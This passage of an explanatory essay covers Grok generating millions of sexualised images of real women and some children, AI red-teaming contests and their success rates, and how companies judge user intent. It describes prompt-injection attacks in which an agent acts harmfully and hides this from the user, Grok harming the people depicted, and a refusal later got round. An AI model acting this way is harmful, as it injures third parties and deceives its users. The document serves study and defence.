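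Requests to undress people surged in late December. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, examined 20,000 images that Grok generated between December 25 and January 1. In 53% of them, people wore very little, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. On December 31, Musk posted a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days after Musk's post, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

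That is a fourteenfold rise, but Musk's post may not explain all of it. The feature for altering pictures was new, and the trend had already begun. The pictures also helped it spread, since anyone who saw one could see how to make another. Still, Musk, who owned the company, had presented the feature as a joke to an enormous audience when people were already using it on strangers.

There are two main estimates of how many of the images were sexualised:

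- The New York Times ran 525,000 of the images through software that looked for women and for sexual content, and reporters checked a selection by hand. It estimated conservatively that 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, showed sexualised women.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign and research group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period and classed 65% as sexualised, which implies about three million. It included men and children, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear.

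The two figures are compatible because the CCDH used a broader definition. Neither method established whether the person pictured had consented, so some images may show people who altered their own photographs for fun. Musk's bikini picture would count towards the CCDH's total. But both estimates cover only what Grok posted publicly on X, not what people made privately in its app or on its website.

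The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the estimate rests on only 101 images, the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. The count is also uncertain because it is sometimes hard to tell from a picture whether someone is 17 or 19.

Some of the women were actresses and musicians, but others seemed to be ordinary X users. "Immediately delete this," one wrote on January 5 about a picture of herself. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that someone had a child's "before-school selfie" changed to show her in a bikini. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported that Grok put a bikini on the corpse of Renée Good, whom a US immigration agent had killed that week, and agreed to add a swastika bikini to a photograph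 of a Holocaust survivor.

There is little evidence about what the people making these requests wanted. Some treated the trend as a joke. One user posted that people in 1960 had expected flying cars by 2026, and instead got "hey grok put this guy in a bikini". Others were not joking. Indicator says that people on the messaging app Telegram exchanged tips for getting more out of Grok. It also says that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found that people had used the Grok app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. Nobody can tell from a finished picture whether it was meant as a joke, and the woman in it would have the same reason to be upset either way.

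### What X and the regulators did

In early January, X first put the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who got Grok to make illegal content "will suffer the same consequences as if they upload ...". *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that a post from Grok's own account acknowledged "lapses in safeguards", but a chatbot's post is poor evidence of what its makers are doing.

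On January 8, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week, X said it would stop the account from producing pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not apply to Grok's app or website. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found such pictures were still on the platform.

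Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations in January. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. The craze had peaked within about two weeks. Ofcom published an update on its Grok investigation on October 14, nine months after opening it.

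### How small jokes add up

| | Shopkeeper in the newsroom | Tay | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The owner invited the tricks | Microsoft invited conversation, not abuse; the people insulted had agreed to nothing | xAI offered the function; many of the people pictured had agreed to nothing |
| Who bore the cost | Presumably the companies running the trial | Microsoft, and people such as Zoe Quinn | Mainly women and children in the pictures |
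| Could it be undone? | Mostly: the PlayStation went back and prices could go up again | Partly: Microsoft stopped Tay, but screenshots remained | Hardly: anyone could have saved a copy |
| Scale | Nearly 70 people, over $1,000 | About 93,000 tweets, an unknown share of them abusive | 1.8 to 3 million sexualised images in 9 to 11 days |

The newsroom's jokes were the most elaborate of the three and did the least harm. Long's forgery took research and imagination. Effort limits how far a joke can spread, because few people will copy a trick that takes 140 messages. Grok removed nearly all of that effort, and users on X could digitally undress a stranger with a one-sentence request.

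The people making the requests also saw very little of the total result. Suppose 200 people each ask for one picture of the same woman. Each spends ten seconds on a silly picture and soon forgets it, but she is left with 200 sexual pictures of herself in public and has to ask for the removal of each one. None of the 200 intended that, and any one of them could have held back without making much difference to her, so it is easy for each to feel blameless.

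It is not known whether most of the Grok images came from people like this or from a smaller number who made hundreds each. *Asking Grok* (2026) analysed 169,137 prompts to Grok on X and found that most users prompted it only once and that only 0.4% of prompts were harassment. But more than half of all the prompts asked Grok to check or explain something, so they are poor evidence about the people who asked for bikini images.

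At this scale, even rare abuses become numerous. Children appeared in about one in 200 of the images the CCDH sampled, and at that rate 4.6 million images would include about 23,000 with children. If the newsroom had made 200 pictures, only one would have been this terrible, and somebody would probably have noticed and stopped.

On January 15, a week after X's first restriction, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the picture's direct address could still open it. This harm is harder to undo than the shop's loss of a PlayStation, because a girl cannot make her classmates forget a fake picture of her that they have already seen.

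### Users or designers?

X's comparison with uploading is partly fair. A person who asks for a sexual picture of a colleague has chosen the victim, knows she is real and has no reason to think she agreed. Calling it a joke doesn't change that, and after women had publicly begged people to stop, nobody could claim they didn't know it hurt them.

But when someone uploads a fake made with other software, X only hosts it. Here, xAI's software made the picture and xAI's account published it, more like a print shop that makes a picture to order and hangs it in its own window. The users who asked for the picture are still at fault, but it would be strange to blame only them.

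Tools for undressing people in photographs existed before Grok, but Imran Ahmed, who runs the CCDH, said that none had had Grok's "distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform". MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The New York Times estimate implies that Grok was posting that many sexualised pictures of women roughly every five hours, though videos and still images are not directly comparable.

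The best evidence against xAI is how quickly the numbers fell once X restricted the function. The company could have done this before December, since by then it had had seven months of public warning. It might also have gained from waiting. X's head of product announced record engagement in early January, although he did not mention the pictures.

Designers can reasonably reply that almost any function can be abused. A repeating game is harmless fun for most people, and some users want to see themselves in a swimsuit. Blocking everything that someone might misuse would block many harmless uses too. This defence is stronger for Microsoft than for xAI. Microsoft overlooked an obvious trick, but it took Tay down within a day and accepted responsibility. xAI would also have lost little innocent use by refusing to undress real people, because users who want a picture of themselves in a bikini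 can take one.

Even if xAI deserves more blame, the man who had Grok undress his colleague in a picture is no less responsible. He asked for the picture and added to a craze he could see around him. xAI offered the same service to everyone else on X and left it open after the first victims complained.

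## Public contests and classroom exercises in breaking AI

Anthropic invited a newsroom to trick its AI shopkeeper, and the tricks cost a little over $1,000. Contest organisers invite hundreds or thousands of strangers to trick AI models. They get permission from the companies that own the models, tell contestants what to make the models do, set a time limit, judge the results, award prizes and report the faults to the companies. Informal jailbreakers do something similar for fun, but contestants can do it without breaking a company's terms of service, at least until the contest ends.

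### How the 2023 DEF CON challenge worked

The largest public contest of its time took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. The organisers almost failed to get permission. AI Village, the group of hackers and data scientists that proposed the contest, recalls in its *Generative Red Team Recap* that a few AI companies were interested until ChatGPT came out in November 2022. People then began posting ChatGPT's failures online, and the companies' lawyers and press officers thought the organisers would do the same. By the end of January the organisers had decided to cancel, but a trial with 30 community college students in March and support from the White House brought the companies back. DEF CON had to agree too, because making a model produce hate speech on site would break its code of conduct.

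The organisers promised to hide the models' names from contestants and to wait six months before disclosing any faults. According to their announcement on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people took part over two and a half days. They exchanged 164,208 messages, slightly fewer than the headline claims.

Each contestant had 50 minutes at a laptop to attempt as many of 21 challenges as possible. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list challenges such as making a model reveal a hidden credit card number, get a sum wrong, invent an American law or excuse a human rights abuse. Contestants who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation, and independent judges decided whether it earned points. The top three each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500. The winner, a Stanford student called Cody Ho, said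 that learning about attacks was important but also "just really fun".

Judging whether a model stereotyped someone is harder than judging whether it got a sum wrong. At a rehearsal at Howard University, one grader lacked the cultural background to assess several submissions. AI Village concluded that final grades needed more than one judge.

### Harm from ordinary questions

The organisers published their findings in April 2024, and two news outlets drew nearly opposite conclusions from them. The Washington Post's *Hackers Competed To Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses. Here’s What They Found* (2024, republished by ITPro Today) said that chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their rules but easy to lead into false statements. Judges accepted 76% of submissions claiming to show faulty maths, but only 20% of those claiming to show a model excusing human rights violations. Axios' *Hackers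 force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) described a cat-and-mouse game in which "the mice are winning".

Both conclusions have some support. One of the best-known tricks failed in all 580 tries, but more than half of the submissions succeeded on the credit card task and on the task of gaining access to a fictional company's network. The percentages are easy to misread because contestants submitted only what they believed had worked. Someone who spent 40 minutes failing to make a model defend forced labour, and submitted nothing, is not counted in the 20%.

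Contestants got false answers most reliably by asking questions that contained a false assumption. Qatar is not a significant iron producer, but when one contestant asked how its position as the world's biggest affected the economy, a chatbot replied with details of its large reserves of high-quality ore. In a summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the organisers recognised that anyone could ask such a question by accident. They warned that innocent users who mention their own opinions or circumstances may get the answer they want to hear instead of a true one.

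Ordinary prompts had produced worse results while AI Village was preparing the contest. Someone told an openly available model, "My kids are 3, 5, and 6", and it wrote a detailed story about kidnapping children. At the previous year's convention, a visitor who typed "good nurses" into an image generator got sexual pictures. AI Village regards harm from innocent prompts as the biggest risk of such models. It dropped image generators from the 2023 contest, partly because pictures upset people more than text does. It also kept a therapist on call, but no contestant asked for one.

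A company that looked only at the output might suspect the parent of wanting the kidnapping story. It would need to read the prompt to see that the model was at fault.

### Contests since 2025

More recent contests have focused on AI agents, which can send emails, change files or spend money, so a successful attack can do more than produce bad text. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (July 2025) describes a month-long contest with 44 simulated scenarios. In one, a shopping agent was supposed to refuse to buy a gun for a 14-year-old user. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents powered by 22 models, and over 62,000 attempts succeeded. Every model failed at every kind of task the organisers set.

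Gray Swan (2025), the company that ran the contest, kept the models' names secret throughout and awarded $171,800 in prizes. An AI system judged the attempts first, and contestants could appeal to human experts at British and American government institutes.

Another Gray Swan contest tested a narrower kind of attack, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues reported the results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* To succeed, a contestant usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep its final reply from revealing this to the user. Software checked the agent's action, and a language model judged the reply. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 chats by 464 people, and 8,648 of those chats led to a success.

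Attack success rates differed widely among the 13 models. Attacks succeeded in 8.5% of chats with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% of chats with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, though even Opus failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. A few skilled people strongly influenced the totals. One contestant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

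HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security testers, helped run a ten-day event in September 2025 with 11 puzzles of increasing difficulty. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that about 98% of the 217 active players solved the first task and 34% solved the last. The first figure is high because the researchers counted players as active only if they had solved at least one task, and nearly all of those would have solved the easiest. Of all 504 people who registered, 42% solved the first task and 15% the last.

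Even 15% may be misleading, because many of those who registered never opened the last task. Of the 170 who did, 74 (44%) solved it. HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* presents the event as evidence that layered defences "still win", which is generous given how many people beat them.

Singapore's contest in January 2026 was smaller and stricter. IMDA (2026), the government agency behind it, invited more than 80 testers from 14 countries, trained them, and gave them three hours to extract hidden text from seven simulated apps, first in English and then in a regional language. The rules banned using brute force, trying to crash the apps, and sharing answers. Between about 22% and 59% of attempts succeeded, depending on the type of technique.

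### Why the success rates are not comparable

The same contest can produce very different attack success rates, depending on what the organisers divide by.

| Contest | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | Accepted submissions, out of all submissions | 42% |
| DEF CON, 2023 | Accepted submissions, out of all conversations | 15% |
| Agent contest, 2025 | Successes, out of all attempts | 3.4% |
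| Agent contest, 2025 | Successes, out of user sessions (average) | 12.7% |
| Hidden-instruction contest, 2026 | Successes, out of all chats | 3.2% |
| Hidden-instruction contest, 2026 | Successes, out of attacks submitted for judging | 12.8% |
| HackerOne event, 2025 | Active players who solved the last task | 34% |
| Singapore, 2026 | Successes, out of attempts, by kind of technique | 22–59% |

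Measured by attempts or chats, the 2025 and 2026 contests had almost the same rate. A reader who saw only the 3.2% from 2026 and the 12.7% from 2025 might conclude that AI had become four times safer in a year, or five times safer since 2023 if the comparison were with that year's 15%.

The rates would need more than a shared unit to be comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must measure its quantity accurately. To illustrate a failure of the first condition, they imagine a medical study that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. The second treatment could look better just because its patients had less time to die.

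The contests also differ in what counts as a failure and how strictly it is judged. Getting a sum wrong is a much milder failure than leaking a patient's records, and stricter judging lowers the success rate without making any model safer. Some of the DEF CON models were research models with little safety training. In the 2026 contest, contestants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action to cause, which a real attacker rarely would. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-step attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen in the real world.

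Comparisons within one contest are more reliable. In the 2026 contest, each contestant saw the models under random false names, so nobody could single out a famous company's model. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, and the number of attackers was not clearly related to a model's attack success rate. The success rates of 0.5% against Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro are therefore good evidence that Opus resisted these attacks better, though not that it was safe.

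A contest can show that a determined person could get an agent to leak medical records, but not how many ordinary users mean harm. The organisers asked everyone to attack and offered them money for doing it well, so nearly all contestants tried. A company that wants to know how many of its customers would attempt an attack needs evidence from those customers.

### What persistence does to a low rate

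An attacker needs only one success, so a low success rate per attempt can be misleading. Suppose that each attempt has a 3.4% chance of success, as in the 2025 contest, and that the attempts are independent. Each attempt then fails 96.6% of the time, so the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.966¹⁰, or about 71%, and the chance of at least one success is 29%. After 100 attempts, that chance rises to 97%. In general, for *n* attempts that each have a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

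By the same formula, a model that fails on 0.5% of attempts would have a 39% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. A company whose agent reads thousands of emails a day cannot rely on a low failure rate alone.

Real attempts are not independent, however. People learn from failure, which can make the tenth attempt better than the first. They also get stuck. If a model refuses a request because the person's aim is clear, it will probably refuse a slightly reworded version too.

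The average also doesn't show how much targets differ. Suppose 6.8% of attempts succeed against half of the targets and none succeed against the other half. The average is still 3.4%, but someone who makes 100 attempts on a randomly chosen target has a 50% chance of success instead of 97%, because they will almost certainly break a target from the first half but never one from the second.

Whether an attack works also depends partly on chance. Dziemian and colleagues found that many successful attacks failed when repeated on the same model, and IMDA saw identical prompts leak data on one attempt but not on another. A prompt that fails once may therefore work when sent again, though the two attempts are not fully independent.

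People who copy successful attacks need far fewer attempts than the contestants who found them through trial and error. The researchers behind the 2025 contest selected up to five strong attacks for each combination of task and model, and tried them on 19 models. With one query per task, the models broke their rules on between 20% and 60% of tasks, and with ten queries most models came close to 100%. One reason for organisers to be careful about what they publish is that a stranger could start from the winning entries.

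The calculation also leaves out the risk of suspension, which contests deliberately remove. On an ordinary service, the company may notice the first 30 attempts and suspend the account before the attacker makes the other 70.

### Teenagers who audited AI

Young people can do useful testing without trying to make a model say anything dangerous. In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran two-hour workshops for 17 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in a US East Coast city. They asked the teenagers to "break" an image generator, Google's image search and its search bar. Breaking a system meant getting a result that was wrong, that the teenager disagreed with, or that might hurt people. The researchers paid them $10 an hour and told them not to enter personal information or anything unsuitable for school.

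The teenagers started from what they knew. One who crocheted saw that the stitches in a generated picture were not real stitches, and another who knew a lot about sharks spotted the wrong species. Two at different tables tried "brain rot", a slang term they expected the image generator not to recognize. One asked for a picture of the "future president" a few days before the 2024 election, gasped when the picture showed one of the candidates, and showed the others, who then tried election prompts too. The researchers agreed with all 32 log entries in which a teenager claimed to have broken a system.

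The researchers then gave a 15-minute lesson on bias, and the teenagers tested the same systems again. Prompts about identity, such as race, gender or occupation, rose from 11% to 48% of the total. Harmful bias rose from 35% to 70% of the problems they identified, while misinformation fell from 40% to 23%.

The lesson changed what the teenagers looked for, but it is less clear whether it made them better testers. Its examples included an image search for "secretary" that returned mostly white women, so they may have just looked for more of what they had seen. No comparison group tested twice without a lesson, and most of the 17 already had some experience with computing. The teenagers used fewer prompts to check facts in the second round, so the lesson may have helped them find one kind of fault but made them less likely to find another.

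Finally, the teenagers used a form that showed the results of two prompts side by side. One teenager compared "soccer player" with "ballet dancer" and got mostly men for the first and mostly women for the second. The form had them score the harm from 1 to 5, choose emojis for how it made them feel, explain who could be hurt and suggest an improvement. Two teenagers who had not tested for social bias even after the lesson did so once they could compare pictures.

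Most wanted the reports to go to the people who built the AI. One expected companies to ignore the reports because "they just want money".

### What structure adds to curiosity

The teenagers laughed together as they worked, much as the children with talking toys did. The workshop also gave the teenagers a way to turn a funny result into a complaint that somebody else could check. Comparing two prompts side by side is a more systematic version of what some of the younger children did when they changed one detail of a question to their toys.

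DEF CON's organisers asked for stronger evidence at their second contest, in 2024. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that contestants tested a single model and had to show that a prompt was statistically likely to produce a bad answer, whereas one bad screenshot had previously been enough. The contest defined a flaw as a significant departure from the model's published documentation, so contestants did not have to invent their own standard. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that 495 people took part, and that a panel from the model's own safety programme decided when to change the documentation and paid for reports that showed a change was needed.

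Assigned goals can also get people to test things they might not choose themselves. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours to attempt nine tasks on a small model trained on Italian and English. The tasks included getting the model to show gender bias, violate privacy and reveal a secret word. The students produced 1,364 conversations, about 28 each, which the researchers labelled and published because such examples were scarce in Italian.

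But people with a time limit and a scoreboard tend to go for easy points. In one earlier exercise that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, testers kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. DEF CON's contestants had 2,350 conversations about the hidden credit card and only 191 about whether models overcorrected for bias. The bias task required comparing answers about two groups and probably seemed less exciting than stealing a card number. Organisers who care about a neglected fault can assign it to someone or offer more points for finding it.

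### Is red teaming for show?

Feffer and colleagues use the phrase "security theater" because they worry that red teaming can reassure regulators without making anyone safer. A company can announce that thousands of hackers have tested its model and then change nothing. Only three of the six exercises the researchers examined led to the publication of specific examples of harmful behaviour, so outsiders often could not check what the testers had found or whether anyone had fixed it.

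In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) make a different criticism, based on 26 interviews and visits to three public events. The public gets to test only systems that companies have already built, and has no say in whether or how to build them. For example, a teenager can report that an image generator draws every entrepreneur as a white man, but she had no part in choosing the pictures it was trained on. Singh and colleagues do value the events as education, because people learn how AI fails by making it fail. People gain this benefit even if the company does not respond to what they find, though companies usually advertise a different one.

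Microsoft's testers defend red teaming by making modest claims for it. In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel et al. (2024) include among their lessons that red teaming is not the same as measuring safety and that AI safety will never be "solved". In the 2025 version, they accept that some scepticism is healthy. They have an interest in defending their jobs, but they are right to distinguish red teaming from measuring safety. A tester who finds one way to make an agent leak a password has found something worth fixing, even if nobody knows how common such leaks are. However, failing to find a fault does not prove that there is none.

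Testing again after the company has had time to respond is a better answer to the charge that these contests are theatre. Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks from their contest on Gemini 3 Pro, a newer Google model that had not been included. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model resists these attacks better, but the contest may not be the reason, and a model can learn to resist known attacks without resisting new ones. The researchers shared the attacks on each participating company's models with that company, and the full collection with the British and American government institutes. They plan to hold new contests every quarter with fresh scenarios, which would be a harder test of whether the companies' fixes work beyond the attacks they have already seen.

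## The same request from a curious user and a malicious one

Contest organisers know why people are attacking a model, because they invited them to. A company running an ordinary chatbot sees only what people type, and two people can type the same words for opposite reasons. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) pairs test questions with an innocent background and a malicious one. In one malicious background, the person wants to learn about common network defences so they can get past them. An administrator deciding which defences to install could ask the same question.

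A filter that reads only the question cannot tell the curious user from the malicious one, however good it is. It can only estimate how often such a question comes from someone who means harm. The rating scale in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, allows for this with a middle category for requests that may look harmless but could serve a malicious purpose.

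### How models and people judge an unclear request

Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, tested how well language models judge purpose from a single message. They used 11 models, all now more than a year old, to filter harmful requests disguised with eight jailbreak methods. Each model scored requests from 0 (definitely harmful) to 4 (definitely harmless), and the filter blocked anything below 2.

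Models can be misled about a user's purpose. The filters did well when the disguise was obvious, blocking an average of 98% of the requests written with one such method. But they let through an average of 75% of those written with a method that made them resemble ordinary questions. When the researchers wrote more elaborate disguises of their own, about nine in ten got through.

A filter given descriptions of the new disguises let through far fewer attacks, between 4% and 28% of one kind. But Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test it on innocent requests, so its false positive rate is unknown, and it may have stopped more attacks partly by blocking more messages of every kind.

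The researchers also asked 95 people whether a chatbot should answer seven requests that could come from either a curious user or a malicious one. They told respondents that refusing might turn away normal users and that answering might help malicious ones.

| What the user asks for, and why | Inclined to refuse | Neutral or unsure | Inclined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of pornographic sites, to block them for a child | 72.6% | 17.9% | 9.5% |
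| How someone made a bomb in a school laboratory, after hearing about it | 66.3% | 21.1% | 12.6% |
| How hackers broke into a website, after seeing the news | 34.7% | 42.1% | 23.2% |
| How a thief carried out a burglary, after seeing the news | 23.1% | 29.5% | 47.4% |
| How scammers get personal information, to protect one's own | 14.7% | 28.4% | 56.9% |
| Common scams, to check whether one's parents have fallen for one | 13.7% | 32.6% | 53.7% |
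| Common gaslighting tactics, to recognise manipulation | 12.6% | 37.9% | 49.5% |

The subject of a request seems to have mattered more to respondents than the reason for it. The parent who wanted to block pornographic sites met the most opposition, even though the purpose was protective and a list of such sites is much less dangerous than instructions for a bomb. The person who was merely curious about a burglary met little opposition. Some respondents may have suspected a child posing as a parent, and others may have disliked the idea of a chatbot producing the list. The survey cannot separate these explanations, and it did not include a partial answer as an option. With only 95 respondents, the large gaps are more reliable than the exact percentages.

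In a separate question, 66.3% said a chatbot had refused a request of theirs that they considered legitimate. They were judging their own requests, but only they knew why they had asked.

### Why most alarms can be false

If few people mean harm, even a good detector will flag mostly harmless people. In an invented example, 1,000 of the 100,000 people who try to get past a refusal mean harm. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,000. It flags 900 people who mean harm and 4,950 who don't, so only about 15% of its flags are correct.

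Suppose the company then checks the flagged users for a second sign, which 80% of harmful users and 5% of harmless users show. If the two signs are independent, 720 harmful users and about 248 harmless ones remain flagged, so about 74% of the flagged users are harmful. But the company now misses 280 harmful users instead of 100.

Independence here means that harmless users who show the first sign are no more likely than other harmless users to show the second, which is often untrue. A crime novelist who asks about poisons may show both signs because of the same plot. If 40% of the harmless users flagged by the first sign also show the second, the two signs together flag 1,980 harmless users and 720 harmful ones, so only 27% of the flags are right. If the second sign just repeated the first, the figure would stay at 15%.

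The same calculation can be done with odds, starting from one harmful user for every 99 harmless ones. The first sign multiplies those odds by 18 (90% divided by 5%) and an independent second sign multiplies them by 16 (80% divided by 5%), which gives odds of 288 to 99, or a probability of about 74%. The correlated sign multiplies the odds by only 2 (80% divided by 40%).

The result also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of people who meant harm to begin with:

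| Share who mean harm | Flags that are right: one sign | Two independent signs | Two correlated signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 22% | 3% |
| 1% | 15% | 74% | 27% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% | 80% |

Nobody seems to have published what share of people who try jailbreaks are malicious. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. At three to one, a quarter of those uses would be malicious, and about 86% of the example detector's flags would be correct. But the estimate counts uses, not people, and a professional scammer may use a chatbot all day. It also covers people asking about scams, most of whom presumably didn't need a jailbreak.

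### Which signs of intent help

Companies' misuse reports are the best public evidence of how malicious users behave, but they describe only the people the companies caught. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), for example, analysed 832 accounts, all of which Anthropic had already banned for malicious cyber activity. Such reports can show that attackers often do something, but they rarely show how often innocent users do it too, and without knowing that, nobody can work out how many flags for that behaviour would be correct.

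Persistence in pursuing one harmful result is a useful sign of malicious intent. OpenAI banned the accounts of a Russian-speaking malware developer who kept returning to the same code across conversations. It thought this looked like "ongoing development rather than occasional testing". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user linked to China's local security services who asked Claude for a weekly report on people likely to cause "unrest". Claude refused, but the user tried again and got guidance that named ten private citizens to bring under "control".

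The number of attempts is much less informative, since someone who reuses one jailbreak for erotica can make as many as an attacker. Anthropic also describes an AI lab that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its hidden reasoning. Those requests would have looked much like a large security test. The lab then used the successful techniques in a bigger campaign to copy Claude's abilities.

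A persistent user may never ask for anything alarming. One buyer used Claude to find military-related goods for Russian customers and get around European trade controls. The work consisted of price requests, tender documents and supplier searches, and Anthropic says each request seemed mundane. Only someone who read many of them together would have seen the purpose.

A demand for usable detail is a better guide to the harm an answer could do than to the person's motive. A curious user may lose interest once the model complies, while someone who plans to use the answer needs quantities, working code and help when something fails. But honest chemists and programmers need those things too. When ChatGPT refused the malware developer's openly malicious requests, the developer asked for pieces of code that were harmless on their own.

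Expertise isn't a good reason for suspicion either. Guru and colleagues gave each banned account a risk score out of 100. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of an account's score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of different attack techniques was just as weak a guide.

Naming a target rules out many innocent explanations for a request. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who has since become prime minister. The plan included using fake email accounts to pose as foreign residents and send complaints to politicians. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), ChatGPT refused, and about two weeks later the user returned and asked for help polishing a status report on the same campaign.

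This case was strong because it combined a real person, a plan to deceive the public and a later report that the plan was under way. A name alone is not enough, since biographers, satirists and angry employees all write about real people.

OpenAI could then look for evidence outside the chat. It found one of the campaign's hashtags on X and other sites, with memes that attacked Takaichi. These posts showed that someone was carrying out the plan, although hardly anyone had seen them and none of the YouTube videos had more than four views. In OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), investigators similarly traced posts written with ChatGPT to X accounts that were probably fake.

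Action outside the chat is the strongest of these signs, because someone who is only curious about a chatbot has no reason to run a smear campaign. Guru and colleagues' analysis is consistent with this. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a network averaged 56.4 on the risk score, against 46.8 for all 832 accounts. Part of that gap arises because the score itself includes actual or potential consequences. Security professionals also break into live networks with the owner's permission, so a company would need to check for permission before treating such work as an attack. Evidence of action outside the chat also tends to come late, and the smear campaign had already begun by the time OpenAI could match the hashtag.

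Concealment can be hard to interpret. Anthropic describes five cases in which biologists used Claude for research that could lead to medicines or to weapons. Some reached it through resellers that hid the users' location, and one platform used a service that kept no record of conversations. Claude is not available in the scientists' countries, so they had a reason to hide their location even if their work was harmless. Anthropic says it does not claim that they intended harm. Hiding the purpose of the work is more suspicious than hiding a location, as when one researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and a viral protein vague in progress reports.

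Users' stated intentions are also a limited guide to the risk they pose. Anthropic argues that people who state a malicious aim are often less sophisticated, since capable attackers know that companies are looking. Some users may not know the aim of their own work. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science and could honestly have said so while helping to build a weapon.

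Reporting a fault to the company is good evidence of good faith, but criminals can do it too. One attacker in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security faults to two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. Failing to report a fault is even weaker evidence of bad faith, because most people who trick a chatbot for fun would never think of writing to its maker.

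These signs are not independent. The crime novelist may return to one murder for weeks, ask for convincing detail and give the victim a name, all for the same book. A company that counted these as three separate pieces of evidence would be far too confident that the novelist was malicious. Evidence from outside the conversation adds more, because writing a novel does not normally involve fake accounts or a break-in.

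### The privacy cost of watching for longer

A company can see most of these signs only if it keeps conversations and compares them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that after software flags an account, trained staff read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant earlier behaviour. They work under confidentiality rules with limited access to users' information. If they find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI tells the police, even if the user has not stated a target, a method and a time.

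The best public figures on the benefit come from OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). The company gave ChatGPT short notes on earlier conversations that had raised serious safety concerns. In tests where the danger emerged across several conversations, safe responses rose by 52% for threats to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI does not give the starting levels, so the 52% rise could mean an increase from 50% to 76% or only from 20% to about 30%. The tests were also OpenAI's own, built around difficult cases.

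OpenAI says that it keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. This is much less intrusive than letting staff browse a full history. But the notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, and the announcement mentions no way for users to read or correct them. Someone whose short story was recorded as a plan could get wary answers for weeks without knowing why.

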